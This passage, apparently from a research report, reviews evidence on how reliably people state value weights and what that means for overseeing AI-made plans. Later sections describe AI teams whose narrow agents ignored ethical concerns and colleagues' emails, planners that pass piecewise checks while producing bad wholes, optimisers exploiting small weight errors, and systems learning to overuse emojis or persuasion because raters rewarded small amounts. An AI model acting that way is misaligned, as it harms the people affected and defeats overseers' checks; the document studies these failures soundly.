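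A correlation of 0.5 is closer to the highest achievable value than it may seem, because 14 choices allow only a rough fit. In a second study, 825 people chose among homes, jobs, colleges or romantic partners, and the average correlations between their stated and fitted weights were 0.48 to 0.51. Simulated participants who knew their weights perfectly and always followed them reached only 0.59 to 0.65. The gap between real and simulated participants was larger on another measure. Stated and fitted weights implied different choices in 14% to 17% of cases for real people, compared with 6% to 7% for simulated ones.

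For someone who wants to act on stated weights, the most useful result is that they predicted people's later choices almost as well as weights fitted to earlier choices. The weights people stated on the first day predicted 82% of the second day's choices, and weights fitted to the first day's choices predicted 84%. Guessing would get a third right. Asking people also took much less work than analysing their behaviour.

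A third study, with 220 participants, connected stated weights with enjoyment. Participants chose among three songs described by tempo, danceability and four other attributes, then listened to all three. Only 40% had picked the song they enjoyed most. Among the rest, those who knew their weights better tended to lose slightly less enjoyment by choosing wrong. Knowing how much one cares about tempo seems to help little if the listed attributes leave out most of what makes a song good.

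*What You Bring to the Table*, a student thesis (Farber, 2026), reports a more pessimistic result. Only 12.9% of 471 people correctly named the attribute that mattered most in their food choices, which is close to chance. However, 27 choices over nine attributes are weak evidence of which attribute mattered most.

### The same question on another day

Moral choices are closer to what an overseer would face than choices between songs or kitchens. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed on up to eight features, including years of life gained, years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions, about two days apart, with 60 comparisons in each. Six of the comparisons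 appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that people would not recognise the repeats.

Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Even someone answering by coin toss could not score above 50% on this measure. Answers were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly divided. In two earlier studies by the same group, each with fewer than 50 people who answered the same questions in ten sessions, the rate was 10% to 18%.

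Changed answers alone don't show that people changed their weights, because even with fixed weights the Bradley–Terry model predicts many changes on close comparisons and few on lopsided ones. So Keswani and colleagues also fitted separate weights to each session. The models for two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but random fitting error would not grow with time, so some people's weights probably drifted within two weeks.

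The drift varied from person to person. The researchers divided participants at the median on both measures. Of the 404 participants, 147 were relatively stable on both and tended to rely more and more on the feature they cared about most. Another 153 were relatively unstable on both and kept shifting importance from one feature to another. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. For the unstable group, the errors also usually grew as more questions separated the prediction from the training data. These participants therefore could not set weights once and reuse them, even over a period of days.

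The change in the stable group may not have been a fault. Someone who uses fewer features in her fourth session may have worked out what she cares about, or she may be tired of reading tables. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but that it cannot tell them apart from choices alone. Asking people for their reasons might help, but their reports are not always accurate. At the end of the last session, the people with the steadiest choices tended to rate more features as influential than they had used.

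The true instability is probably higher than these figures. Two-thirds of the more than 1,200 people who passed the attention checks did not complete three valid sessions. Less consistent people are the most likely to drop out of repeated choice experiments, as Cash and Oppenheimer note when explaining why they waited only a day or two.

### How the form changes the answer

Decision researchers usually find that people adjust their weights only partly when the ranges change. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) varied the ranges and compared the change in people's weights with the change that the theory requires. On an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none, the results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Inferring the weights statistically from people's judgements reduced the error but did not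 remove it.

Suppose an official at the ministry that doubled the width of its cost range holds the weights that favour plan B, but raises the weight on cost by only a third instead of doubling it. After scaling, B still wins, but by about 0.64 to 0.63. If she raises it by less than a sixth, plan A wins. The low end of the experimental results is right at this boundary.

How people are asked makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared direct ratings, swing weights and trade-off questions in two experiments. Direct ratings did not change with the attribute's range. Across the methods, his index values ran from 0.12 to 0.78.

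People who rate importance directly may sensibly ignore the stated range because they have a typical range in mind, such as what hospitals usually cost. They may see no reason to care less about money just because today's two plans cost about the same. Their weights would be good ones for the range they had in mind, and an analyst could ask for that range and use it. But von Nitzsch and Weber tried weights based on such an intuitive range and found them no better than the others.

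Splitting an attribute into parts can also increase its weight. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, described three objectives to people using three, four, five or six attributes in total. The objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. This effect appeared with several methods, but was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options. They suggest that spelling out an attribute on a form makes it more prominent in people's minds.

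Another explanation is that people start by giving every item on the list the same weight and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* builds a model on this idea in order to correct the weights afterwards. To see what it implies, suppose the official's true weights are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and she moves only halfway from equal weights towards them:

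| Items on the form | Lives | Cost | Privacy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, cost, privacy | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 | Plan B |
| Privacy split into three items | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.38 | Plan B |
| Lives split into three items (children, adults, elderly) | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.18 | Plan A |

Some rows add up to 1.01 because of rounding. By her true weights she should build plan A, but she builds it only when the form lists lives three times. The halfway adjustment is invented, but the example shows that even a neutral-looking form with one line per attribute can lead to the wrong choice.

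It is less certain how many individuals behave like this. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights anyway, and do not describe what any one person does. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reported a later experiment in which splitting an attribute sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it, and could change which attribute ranked highest. If so, an analyst can't correct for the effect by subtracting a standard amount from the weight of every split attribute.

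Finally, elicitation methods that rest on the same theory can yield different weights. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) found this with five methods, including direct weighting and swing weighting.

### Preferences made while answering

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic proposed that people often have no stored trade-off to look up, so bad measurement may not be the whole problem. People instead build a trade-off when somebody asks, partly out of whatever the question brings to mind. From 1971 onwards, Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that people often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher selling price on the second. Asking for a price draws attention to the size of the prize, because both are amounts of money, while asking for a choice draws more attention to the chance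 of winning.

Moral judgements show the same pattern. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 people on dilemmas that paired killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save only a few. People judged the direct killing to be worse when they rated one action at a time, but better when they saw both. They also favoured the direct killing more often when they answered a matching question, which asks for the number that would make two actions equally acceptable, than when they chose or rated. A trade-off question is a matching question, so the method that makes the official's trade-offs most explicit may also push her towards judging by the number of lives saved.

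But people can't be constructing every preference from scratch, because stated weights predicted four-fifths of the next day's choices. There is also some direct evidence of an underlying order in moral choices. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports a test of transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The choices of all 28 participants were consistent with a single transitive ranking plus random error, although that model fitted badly when the researchers allowed only small error rates. A person can also have one consistent ranking when she chooses and a different one when she sets prices, so a test that uses only one method can't show whether she has a single underlying order.

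The evidence suggests that people have real and fairly lasting views about which familiar attributes matter most to them, but much vaguer views about the rate at which they would exchange one for another. The rate they state therefore depends partly on how they are asked. This does little harm when one plan is clearly better, but the choice between plans A and B depends on whether lives get a weight of 0.55 or 0.60. The official may have no view on that until somebody asks her, and a different question could have led her to a different answer.

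### Weights in use at GiveWell

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, has to compare programmes that save young children from malaria with programmes that give cash to poor families. To do this, it needs a number for how many years of higher income are worth as much as preventing one death. For years, it relied on the answers of its own staff, who disagreed considerably.

In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight surveyed low-income people in Ghana and Kenya, in the kind of communities these charities serve. Relative to raising incomes, they valued saving lives more highly than GiveWell had been assuming. GiveWell then based its 2020 weights 60% on a survey of its donors, 30% on the IDinsight survey and 10% on its staff's views. These percentages are also value weights, but they did not come from a survey.

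The IDinsight survey also showed a limit of the additive model. Some respondents chose the programme that saved lives however much cash the other programme offered. Taken literally, this means that no finite amount of money equals a life, so there is no weight to calculate. Or they might have been refusing to name a price, or the amounts might have stopped meaning anything to them. The respondents' choices look the same in all three cases, so an analyst who needs a number has to decide which explanation applies.

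## What happens as the number of attributes grows

The two hospital plans differ on three attributes. Plans for a whole health service, drawn up by an AI system, could easily differ on forty or a hundred. An official might make a holistic comparison, judging which of two such plans is better overall. Or she might set the value weights a few at a time and have a machine calculate the weighted sum. A longer list of attributes affects these two tasks very differently.

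### Comparing whole outcomes

Most comparisons are hard because each option is better in some ways and worse in others. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, which they revised in 2026, turn this into a formula. For each attribute, take the weighted difference between the two options: the weight times the gap between their scores, with a plus sign if it favours the first option and a minus sign if it favours the second. The ease of the comparison depends on the ratio

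R = |sum of the weighted differences| ÷ sum of their absolute sizes

If the weighted differences are +3 and −2, the first option is ahead by 1 and the absolute sizes add up to 5, so R is 1/5 = 0.2. If they are +3 and +2, R is 5/5 = 1, and there is no trade-off. In the model, a person does little better than a coin toss when R is close to 0 and chooses most reliably when R is 1.

The Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, depends only on the gap between the total scores. Under the second set of weights, plan B beats plan A by 0.05. A third plan that matches A on cost and privacy but averts ten more deaths would also beat A by 0.05. With the β's used earlier (5, 3 and 2), the model predicts that the official will choose A 38% of the time in both cases. That is believable when the alternative is B, but absurd when it is the third plan, which differs from A only in saving ten more people. R is 0.14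 for A against B and 1 for A against the third plan.

The number of attributes does not appear in the formula. If one plan is better on all hundred attributes, R is still 1. Extra attributes make a comparison harder only if they add conflict, but conflict is normal among good options, because a sensible shortlist leaves out any plan that another one beats on everything. Suppose that all the weighted differences are the same size and that each is equally likely to favour either plan. The average value of R then falls as follows:

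| Attributes | Average R |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.08 |

These figures are simple arithmetic, not a result from Shubatt and Yang. For an even number of attributes, the average equals the chance of getting exactly as many heads as tails in that many coin tosses, which is roughly 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of attributes.

The decline is much milder if a few attributes dominate. When one attribute accounts for half of the total absolute difference, the average R is 0.5 no matter how many small attributes share the other half. Two plans with a hundred attributes could therefore be easier to compare than two plans with four, if the official cares far more about lives than about anything else on the list.

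Merging attributes also helps. Suppose three weighted differences are +7, −8 and +4. The first option is ahead by 3, and R is 0.16. Combining the first two into a single difference of −1 leaves the lead at 3 but raises R to 0.6, because part of the adding is already done.

### What the experiments show

To test the formula, Shubatt and Yang asked people to choose phone plans for an imaginary customer. The plans had two, three or four charges: the device, a monthly fee, a fee for data and a quarterly fee for Wi-Fi. Participants knew how much data the customer used, and one plan was always cheaper. They could earn a bonus based on the money they saved. Each participant made 50 choices, including some repeated problems.

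When one plan was better on nearly everything, people contradicted their earlier answer about 5% of the time. At the lowest values of R, they did so more than four times as often, though still much less than the 50% that random choice would produce. They also made more mistakes, took longer and felt less certain. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for how much money was at stake, so it wasn't just because the hard problems were close calls. Choices between gambles and between payments on different dates showed similar patterns. Across the three domains, inconsistent choices were 15 percentage points more common on the hardest problems than on the easiest.

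The phone-plan experiment shows that combining advantages and disadvantages is hard even for someone who has no doubts about the weights. Every attribute was a charge in dollars, and the customer's usage determined how much each one counted. An official trading privacy against deaths must also combine the differences, but she is unsure of the weights. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that their formula leaves out attributes that are hard to trade off for reasons other than their importance, as lives and money probably are. The experiment also used no more than four attributes, and none of the outcomes were moral or unfamiliar. Choices would probably be more inconsistent with forty attributes of that kind, but these results don't show how much more.

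In *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) used a task that didn't even require people to convert charges into a total bill. They showed 112 participants seven pairs of numbers, one pair after another, and asked whether the left-hand or the right-hand numbers had the higher average. In the difficult trials, they paired the same two sets of numbers in different ways. Participants did best when the numbers in each pair were close to each other, although the pairing didn't change the correct answer. Participants seem to have compared the numbers pair by pair instead of working out a total for each side. If officials compare plans in the same way, large differences that offset each other will cause errors even when every figure is in the same unit.

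### Surveys with many attributes

Survey researchers have found more encouraging results with much longer lists. In a conjoint survey, people choose between invented options described in a table of attributes, and researchers use many of these choices to estimate how much each attribute matters. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) lengthened these tables in *Beyond the breaking point?* to see when people would start taking shortcuts.

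In the first study, Americans chose between candidates for the US Senate, described by party, age and positions on same-sex marriage and health care. The researchers added up to 35 facts that should not matter, such as the name of a famous relative. Belonging to the respondent's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points when no facts were added, and by at least 15 points when they were. A second group of respondents, who had less practice at taking surveys, gave similar results.

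People can skip irrelevant facts, so the second study is a better guide to the official's problem. In it, 3,307 people chose between hotel rooms, and the added attributes were things a guest might care about, such as the material of the pillows. The table gives the effect of three of the original attributes on the chance that people chose a room, in percentage points:

| Attribute | No added attributes | 18 added attributes |
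|---|---|---|
| Ocean view instead of mountain view | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Free standard internet instead of paid fast internet | 30.3 | 13.1 |
| King bed and small couch instead of queen bed and large couch | 9.8 | 3.7 |

All three effects fell by more than half, but roughly in proportion. The view's effect was 58% as large as the internet's in the short tables and 63% as large in the long ones. Value weights describe relative importance, so this is somewhat reassuring for a ministry that wants average weights for familiar attributes.

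Bansak and colleagues attribute the decline to people taking shortcuts. Even someone who weighed everything perfectly would show some decline, because a sea view should decide fewer choices when 18 other things also matter. But that reason explains less well why the effects on people's ratings of individual rooms shrank similarly.

The averages also don't show that any single person weighed 22 attributes. If each respondent looked at only a handful, and different people picked different handfuls, all the effects would shrink but their proportions could stay about the same. This is quite plausible, because many participants in the studies by Morris and colleagues chose by a single attribute even when there were only nine. A large survey could then produce sensible weights that no respondent had used, while one official working alone would miss most of the attributes in the table. Bansak and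 colleagues also warn that choosing a senator is a familiar task, and that less common subjects may be harder.

Shortening the table causes a different problem, called masking. If a survey leaves out candidates' positions on the issues, voters guess them from the candidate's party, so the party seems to matter more than it would in a fuller table. Similarly, if a form lists a hospital's cost but not its waiting times, an official may assume that an expensive hospital has shorter waits and put less weight on saving money. That weight will be wrong once somebody adds waiting times to the model.

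### Setting the weights a few at a time

An official who only sets weights never has to consider all forty attributes at once. If preference independence holds, she can compare each of the others with one reference attribute, such as deaths averted. For n attributes, she needs to state n − 1 trade-offs and the shape of each v_k.

If the value of one attribute depends on the level of another, the model needs an extra term for that pair. Allowing for every pair gives

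V(x) = Σ wₖvₖ(xₖ) + Σ wⱼₖvⱼ(xⱼ)vₖ(xₖ)

where the second sum covers all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If larger groups of attributes can also interact in any way at all, she may have to value every combination separately. With just two levels per attribute, there are 2ⁿ combinations.

| Attributes | Trade-offs under independence | Further terms for pairs | Values without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
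| 10 | 9 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 39 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion |

At one answer a minute, the 39 trade-offs would take less than an hour. The pairs would add 13 hours, and a trillion separate values would take about two million years. Answering the 39 trade-offs is realistic. In *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* (2018), Bansak and the same colleagues gave people up to 30 choices each and found only a limited increase in their use of shortcuts.

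Grouping attributes can reduce the number of possible interactions the official has to consider. She could sort forty attributes into eight groups of five, weigh the attributes within each group and then weigh the groups. This still takes 39 trade-offs (four in each group and seven between groups), but she never has to consider more than eight things together. If attributes interact only within their group, and groups interact only as wholes, the number of pairs to consider falls from 780 to 108. This reduction depends on somebody putting the attributes that interact in the same group.

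Even a question about two attributes can be hard, because a trade-off question asks people to find their point of indifference, where R is 0. Shubatt and Yang predict that if people choose from a list of possible answers to such a question, their answers will drift towards the middle of the list. They tested the prediction with gambles, and found the same reversal between choices and prices as Lichtenstein and Slovic. The reversal disappeared when other participants stated, instead of a price, what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each gamble. These participants valued the likely small prizes more highly, as in the direct choices. The reversals may therefore come partly from the difficulty of comparing some gambles with money.

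The same drift in value weights could change which hospital the ministry builds. Suppose the official really thinks that the full cost saving is worth 42 averted deaths and the full privacy improvement is worth 25, so that plan A should win. The form offers answers from 0 to 100. If both her answers drift about a quarter of the way towards the midpoint of 50, the two plans tie, and any further drift makes B the winner. It is an open question whether people's answers about deaths and privacy drift like their answers about gambles.

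### When the value of one attribute depends on another

Suppose the list of forty attributes includes whether a hospital has an operating theatre and whether it has surgeons. In swing weighting, the official starts from a hospital with neither. She sees no value in adding a theatre without surgeons or surgeons without a theatre, so both attributes get a weight of zero, and the additive model assigns no value to a working surgical unit. The model can also overstate value. A backup generator and a second power line are each very valuable to a hospital that has neither, and the additive model counts both in full, even though either adds little once the hospital has the other.

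A decision analyst would say that the list should have deaths averted in place of theatres and generators, which matter because they save lives. Predicting how theatres and surgeons combine to save patients then belongs to the factual side, where AI systems can do it. This is a good answer. It removes many interactions from the value side, which is a reason to list things people care about for their own sake.

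Some interactions remain even then. A plan might involve longer journeys for some patients, higher charges for some and less privacy for some. The official might accept these losses if they fell on different people but refuse to impose all three on the same village. Separate weights for travel, charges and privacy cannot express her objection to the combination. She could add an attribute for how concentrated the losses are, which might restore preference independence. But she has to notice the problem first, and questions about one trade-off at a time would not reveal it. She is more likely to notice it by looking at a whole plan, which gets harder as the number of attributes grows.

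Probably only a few of the 780 pairs matter much, but somebody still has to find out which ones, and a form that assumes preference independence doesn't show where that assumption fails.

### Do good parts make a good whole?

Some proposals for scalable oversight depend on a similar assumption about AI systems' work. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) outlines a method for tasks whose complete solutions are too complex for people to judge. A highly capable AI system, the planner, learns to divide a task into subtasks. A second AI system of roughly human ability solves and judges each subtask, and is regularly trained on human feedback to keep its judgements up to date with people's values. The planner then combines the solutions. The method works only if good solutions to the subtasks lead to a good solution overall. Mai and colleagues call this the part-to-complete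 generalisation hypothesis and say it still needs testing.

They give an example in which preference independence fails. An AI agent has to book dinner for a group, and its planner creates three subtasks: ask a person which restaurants they like, find one that suits everybody, and book a table. A good planner collects everyone's preferences, finds a restaurant they share and books it. A bad one books a table at every restaurant anybody mentions before looking for the one they share. The code for each subtask works properly, so a judge who saw the pieces separately would approve all of them in both cases. But the first booking is useful and the rest are a nuisance, so the value of a booking depends on which others exist, which preference independence rules out.

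The proposed training might not correct this. The planner's reward is a mark for the correctness of the complete solution plus the sum of the marks for its parts. That sum works like an additive value model with equal weights, so it doesn't account for how the parts affect each other. The correctness check could catch the extra bookings only if someone had thought in advance to include a rule against them.

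There is little direct evidence on how often such failures occur. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that even the better-known oversight methods, such as debate between AI systems, have had limited empirical validation. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They compared a single AI agent with teams of agents that ran on the same model and divided up the work. In each of the twelve tasks, such as raising a regional bank's profits or reducing the cost of intensive care, business goals conflicted with ethics.

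With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. The ethics measure was mostly about following the principles Anthropic had published for its models. When people rated a sample of the consultancy proposals by what they would do if carried out, the teams averaged 0.38 out of 1 and single agents 0.72. In the consultancy tasks, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections did not, and often ignored emails from those with broad roles. Agents tended not to follow constraints that nobody had written into their subtasks.

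With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the intensive-care task, but stayed at 0.14 in a task about recommending news articles. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. These experiments did not train a planner on marks for subtasks, so they do not directly test the hypothesis. But they suggest that good parts can fail to make a good whole in realistic work, and that better models sometimes solve this problem, perhaps because each agent considers the whole task.

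Factual judgements have a similar weakness. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that correct research results can lead to a badly overconfident safety assessment if their uncertainties are related. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If all five rely on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be 1 in 10. A reviewer who checked the studies one at a time would see no difference between these cases.

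Mai and colleagues suggest a way to test whether good parts produce good wholes. Non-experts would give feedback on the parts of risky tasks that normally require an expert, and researchers would then evaluate the complete solutions. The hypothesis would gain support if experts rated these solutions about as highly as ones from a planner trained on expert feedback about whole solutions. Tasks whose parts strongly affect each other would be the most informative, because success on tasks with independent parts would provide little evidence about the dinner problem.

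They also propose three ways to make the hypothesis more likely to hold. One is to restrict how the planner can combine the parts. A ban on loops inside loops, for example, would have prevented the extra bookings, but it would not prevent failures with a different structure. Another is to keep the subtasks fairly large, because cutting a task into very simple pieces moves the difficult decisions into how the pieces are combined, which nobody judges. Splitting work too finely can also hurt performance. *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench v2, a set of computer tasks for AI agents, the success rate first rose and then fell as the workflow was split into more steps.

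The remaining proposal is to have the human-level judge read a summary of the complete solution. It is the only one of the three in which a judge considers the whole solution, so it has the best chance of revealing an interaction that nobody anticipated. However, the judge depends on what the summary includes. For example, "The agent booked a table at a restaurant everyone likes" is true of both dinner programs, so a judge who read only that summary could not tell them apart.

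## How accurate the weights have to be

An official's value weights can change depending on the day, the form used and the length of the list. This matters only to the extent that it makes her decisions worse. In research going back to the 1930s, rough weights have often done nearly as well as exact ones. This is probably the best technical argument for letting people set the weights.

### Equal weights against experts

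In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared several ways of turning the same information into a prediction. In one dataset, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 scores from a personality test to judge which of 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic and which neurotic. In two others, graduate students at Illinois and at Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by peers. A fourth compared an admissions committee's ratings of applicants with what the faculty thought of the same students later. In the last, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and shade, with feedback after each attempt. The table gives the correlations with the true answers:

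| Prediction | People's own judgements | Weights fitted to those judgements | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
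| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The random-weight figures are averages over 10,000 sets of weights with the right signs but otherwise arbitrary values. On average, random weights did at least as well as the people in every row, and equal weights did better still. The committee's figure of 0.19 is based on only 23 students, but the rows above it come from larger samples.

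The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying the three features in pairs and adding the products, so how much one feature mattered always depended on the others. A simple sum of the features still correlated with these values at 0.97. So ignoring interactions between attributes sometimes does little harm, at least when they all act in the same direction, as they did here.

Dawes's explanation is that people know which information matters and in which direction, but are bad at adding it up. He cites a study in which doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings were almost useless for predicting how long the patients survived, but a statistical model that used the features they had coded did predict survival. This suits the proposed division of labour quite well, since people would choose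 the attributes and a machine would add them up.

Unlike value weights, all five tasks had correct answers. But the reason rough weights did well in them is mathematical, so it applies to scores of any kind.

### When attributes rise together and when they don't

Take two attributes, each rescaled to have a variance of 1 across the available options, and let r be the correlation between them. Score every option once with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and again with equal weights. The correlation between the two sets of scores is

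√(0.5(1 + r) / (0.52 + 0.48r))

This is a special case of a formula in McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*. The table shows the result for several values of r, along with the corresponding figures for someone whose true weights are 0.75 and 0.25:

| Correlation between the attributes | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 against equal weights | Weights 0.75 and 0.25 against equal weights |
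|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| −0.7 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| −0.9 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

To see where the pattern comes from, split the first score into two parts:

0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ = 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)

The first part is the equal-weights score, and the second is the correction for the true weights. If the attributes rise and fall together, options vary a lot in the sum of their attributes but little in the difference between them, so the correction hardly matters. At r = 0.5, the first part has a standard deviation of 0.87 and the second only 0.10. If the attributes trade off against each other, the sums are similar and the differences vary widely. At r = −0.9, the standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.19, so the correction affects the ranking almost as much as the equal-weights score does.

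Good students tend to have both good grades and good test scores, which helps equal weights perform well in data like Dawes's. McClelland argues that in real decisions this correlation reverses once a committee removes every dominated option, meaning any option that another one matches or beats on all attributes. Among the applicants who remain, those with higher grades have lower test scores. From simulations, McClelland estimates that in typical problems with two attributes, the correlation among undominated options lies between −0.7 and −1.0. He also cites real cases, including a correlation of −0.87 between quality and low cost among eight undominated cars.

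With more attributes, the correlations can't all be so negative. For k attributes, the average can't be lower than −1/(k − 1), which is −0.14 for eight. Rough weights can nevertheless go badly wrong. McClelland restates a result that Einhorn and Hogarth published in 1975: if every pair of attributes has the same correlation ρ, scores from equal weights correlate with the true scores at no less than

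√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

For eight attributes, this minimum is 0.75 when ρ is 0.5, which is why people who work with test scores don't need to worry much about weights. When ρ is −0.11, the mildest trade-off McClelland considered for eight attributes, the minimum is 0.17. The minimum applies when the person cares about only one of the eight attributes, but someone who cares mostly about one will also get a poor ranking.

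### What a wrong choice costs

An official who has to build one hospital only needs to pick a plan close to the best, and she may well do that even if her ranking of all the plans is mostly wrong.

In McClelland's example, the undominated options lie on the quarter circle x₁² + x₂² = 1. With true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the best option is (0.95, 0.32), which is worth 0.79. Someone using equal weights would choose (0.71, 0.71), which is worth 0.71 by the true weights, or 90% of the maximum. Yet across the whole arc, the equal-weights scores account for only about 12% of the variance in the true scores. Getting the order of the weights wrong is much more harmful. Someone who gives 0.75 to the less important attribute and 0.25 to the other loses 40% of the attainable value.

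The Automobile Club of Southern California, for example, set weights for 11 attributes of cars. Among 24 cars, the best one scored 68 by the club's weights. With equal weights, the top car was one that scored 59 by the club's weights, 13% lower. With weights based only on how the club ranked the attributes by importance, the top car was the same as the club's.

It is also possible to put a limit on the loss from wrong weights without knowing the full list of options. The following derivation is a simple one and does not come from McClelland or Dawes. Let wₖ be the official's true weights and uₖ the weights she uses. Plan A is the best by her true weights, but she chooses plan B. Let dₖ be A's score on attribute k minus B's. Her loss is

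Σ wₖdₖ = Σ (wₖ − uₖ)dₖ + Σ uₖdₖ

The last sum is A's lead over B under the weights she used. It can't be positive, because she chose B. The loss is therefore no larger than the other sum, which in turn is no larger than

(sum of the absolute weight errors) × (largest gap between the plans on any attribute)

Suppose the official's true weights are the first set in the hospital example (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), but she uses the second (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). The errors are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 0.20. The largest gap between the plans is 0.4, so the loss can't exceed 0.08. The actual loss is 0.675 − 0.655 = 0.02. By her true weights, that is worth about three averted deaths, a small loss compared with the 60 or 90 deaths the plans avert.

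Many errors from elicitation methods are of a similar size. In the earlier example of someone who moves only halfway from equal weights to her true ones, the form with one line per attribute cut the weight on lives from 0.60 to 0.47. The errors in the weights add up to 0.26, so they could make her lose at most about 0.10 in value when choosing between these two plans.

### When the options become more extreme

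The size of the gaps matters as much as the size of the errors. Suppose every gap between the two plans is ten times as wide, so that A averts 300 more deaths while B costs £400 million less and is far better for privacy. The gaps now extend well beyond the original ranges, and the largest measures 4 on the original scale. With the same weight errors, the bound rises to 0.8 and the actual loss to 0.2, which is worth about 33 deaths. The official could widen the ranges and rescale the weights, but the loss would still be about 33 deaths, because she would be making the same mistake about how much money and privacy a life is worth.

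Powerful optimisation tends to produce such gaps. An AI system that searches millions of plans for the highest score will find unusual ones, including some that do extremely well on one attribute and extremely badly on another. Good results on ordinary plans provide little protection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a measure can correlate with what people value across a reference set even though maximising the measure does not maximise what they value. The paper also notes that not every imperfect measure becomes harmful under stronger optimisation.

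A good reply in defense of rough weights is that better options can more than make up for errors in the weights. Suppose AI systems make every option on McClelland's quarter circle ten times as good. Equal weights then select an option worth 7.1, when the best is worth 7.9. The loss is ten times as large as before but still only 10% of the best option's value, and people get nine times what perfect weights could have given them before.

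The reply works as long as the new plans are no worse than the present on any attribute, because a plan chosen with any positive weights will then be an improvement. It can fail when plans make some attribute worse than it is now to gain on others. The bound applies to the status quo too, so an official with wrong weights could approve a plan that is worse by her true weights than doing nothing. She could reject every plan that makes anything worse, but that would also rule out a plan that averts hundreds of deaths and costs slightly more than the current hospital.

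*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) analyses how bad outcomes can get when an AI agent's objective includes every attribute people care about and always counts more of each as better, but may trade them off at the wrong rates. If the possible outcomes are bounded, some objective of this kind pushes human value to or below a given level exactly when at least one undominated outcome is that bad. In the paper's example, an agent runs a restaurant, and its objective increases with both meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some objectives of this kind, the optimum is to sacrifice satisfaction completely and serve as many cheap meals as possible.

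The theorem shows that such objectives exist but, as Cross and colleagues stress, not how likely they are. It also puts no limit on how wrong the trade-offs can be, while the loss bound depends on the size of the errors. The two results are compatible. An overseer whose weights are roughly right is protected until the gaps become very wide. If the weights could be anything, the only protection left is that the agent will never choose a dominated outcome.

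Wide ranges create a further problem. The bound assumes that the functions vₖ are correct, but people may have considered them only for moderate levels. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, describes features that are good in small amounts and bad in large ones. A few emojis may make an answer friendlier, so human raters reward them, and the AI system learns to put emojis everywhere. Her more serious example is persuasion. A little may help a student learn, but an AI system trained only on feedback about small amounts may learn that more is always better.

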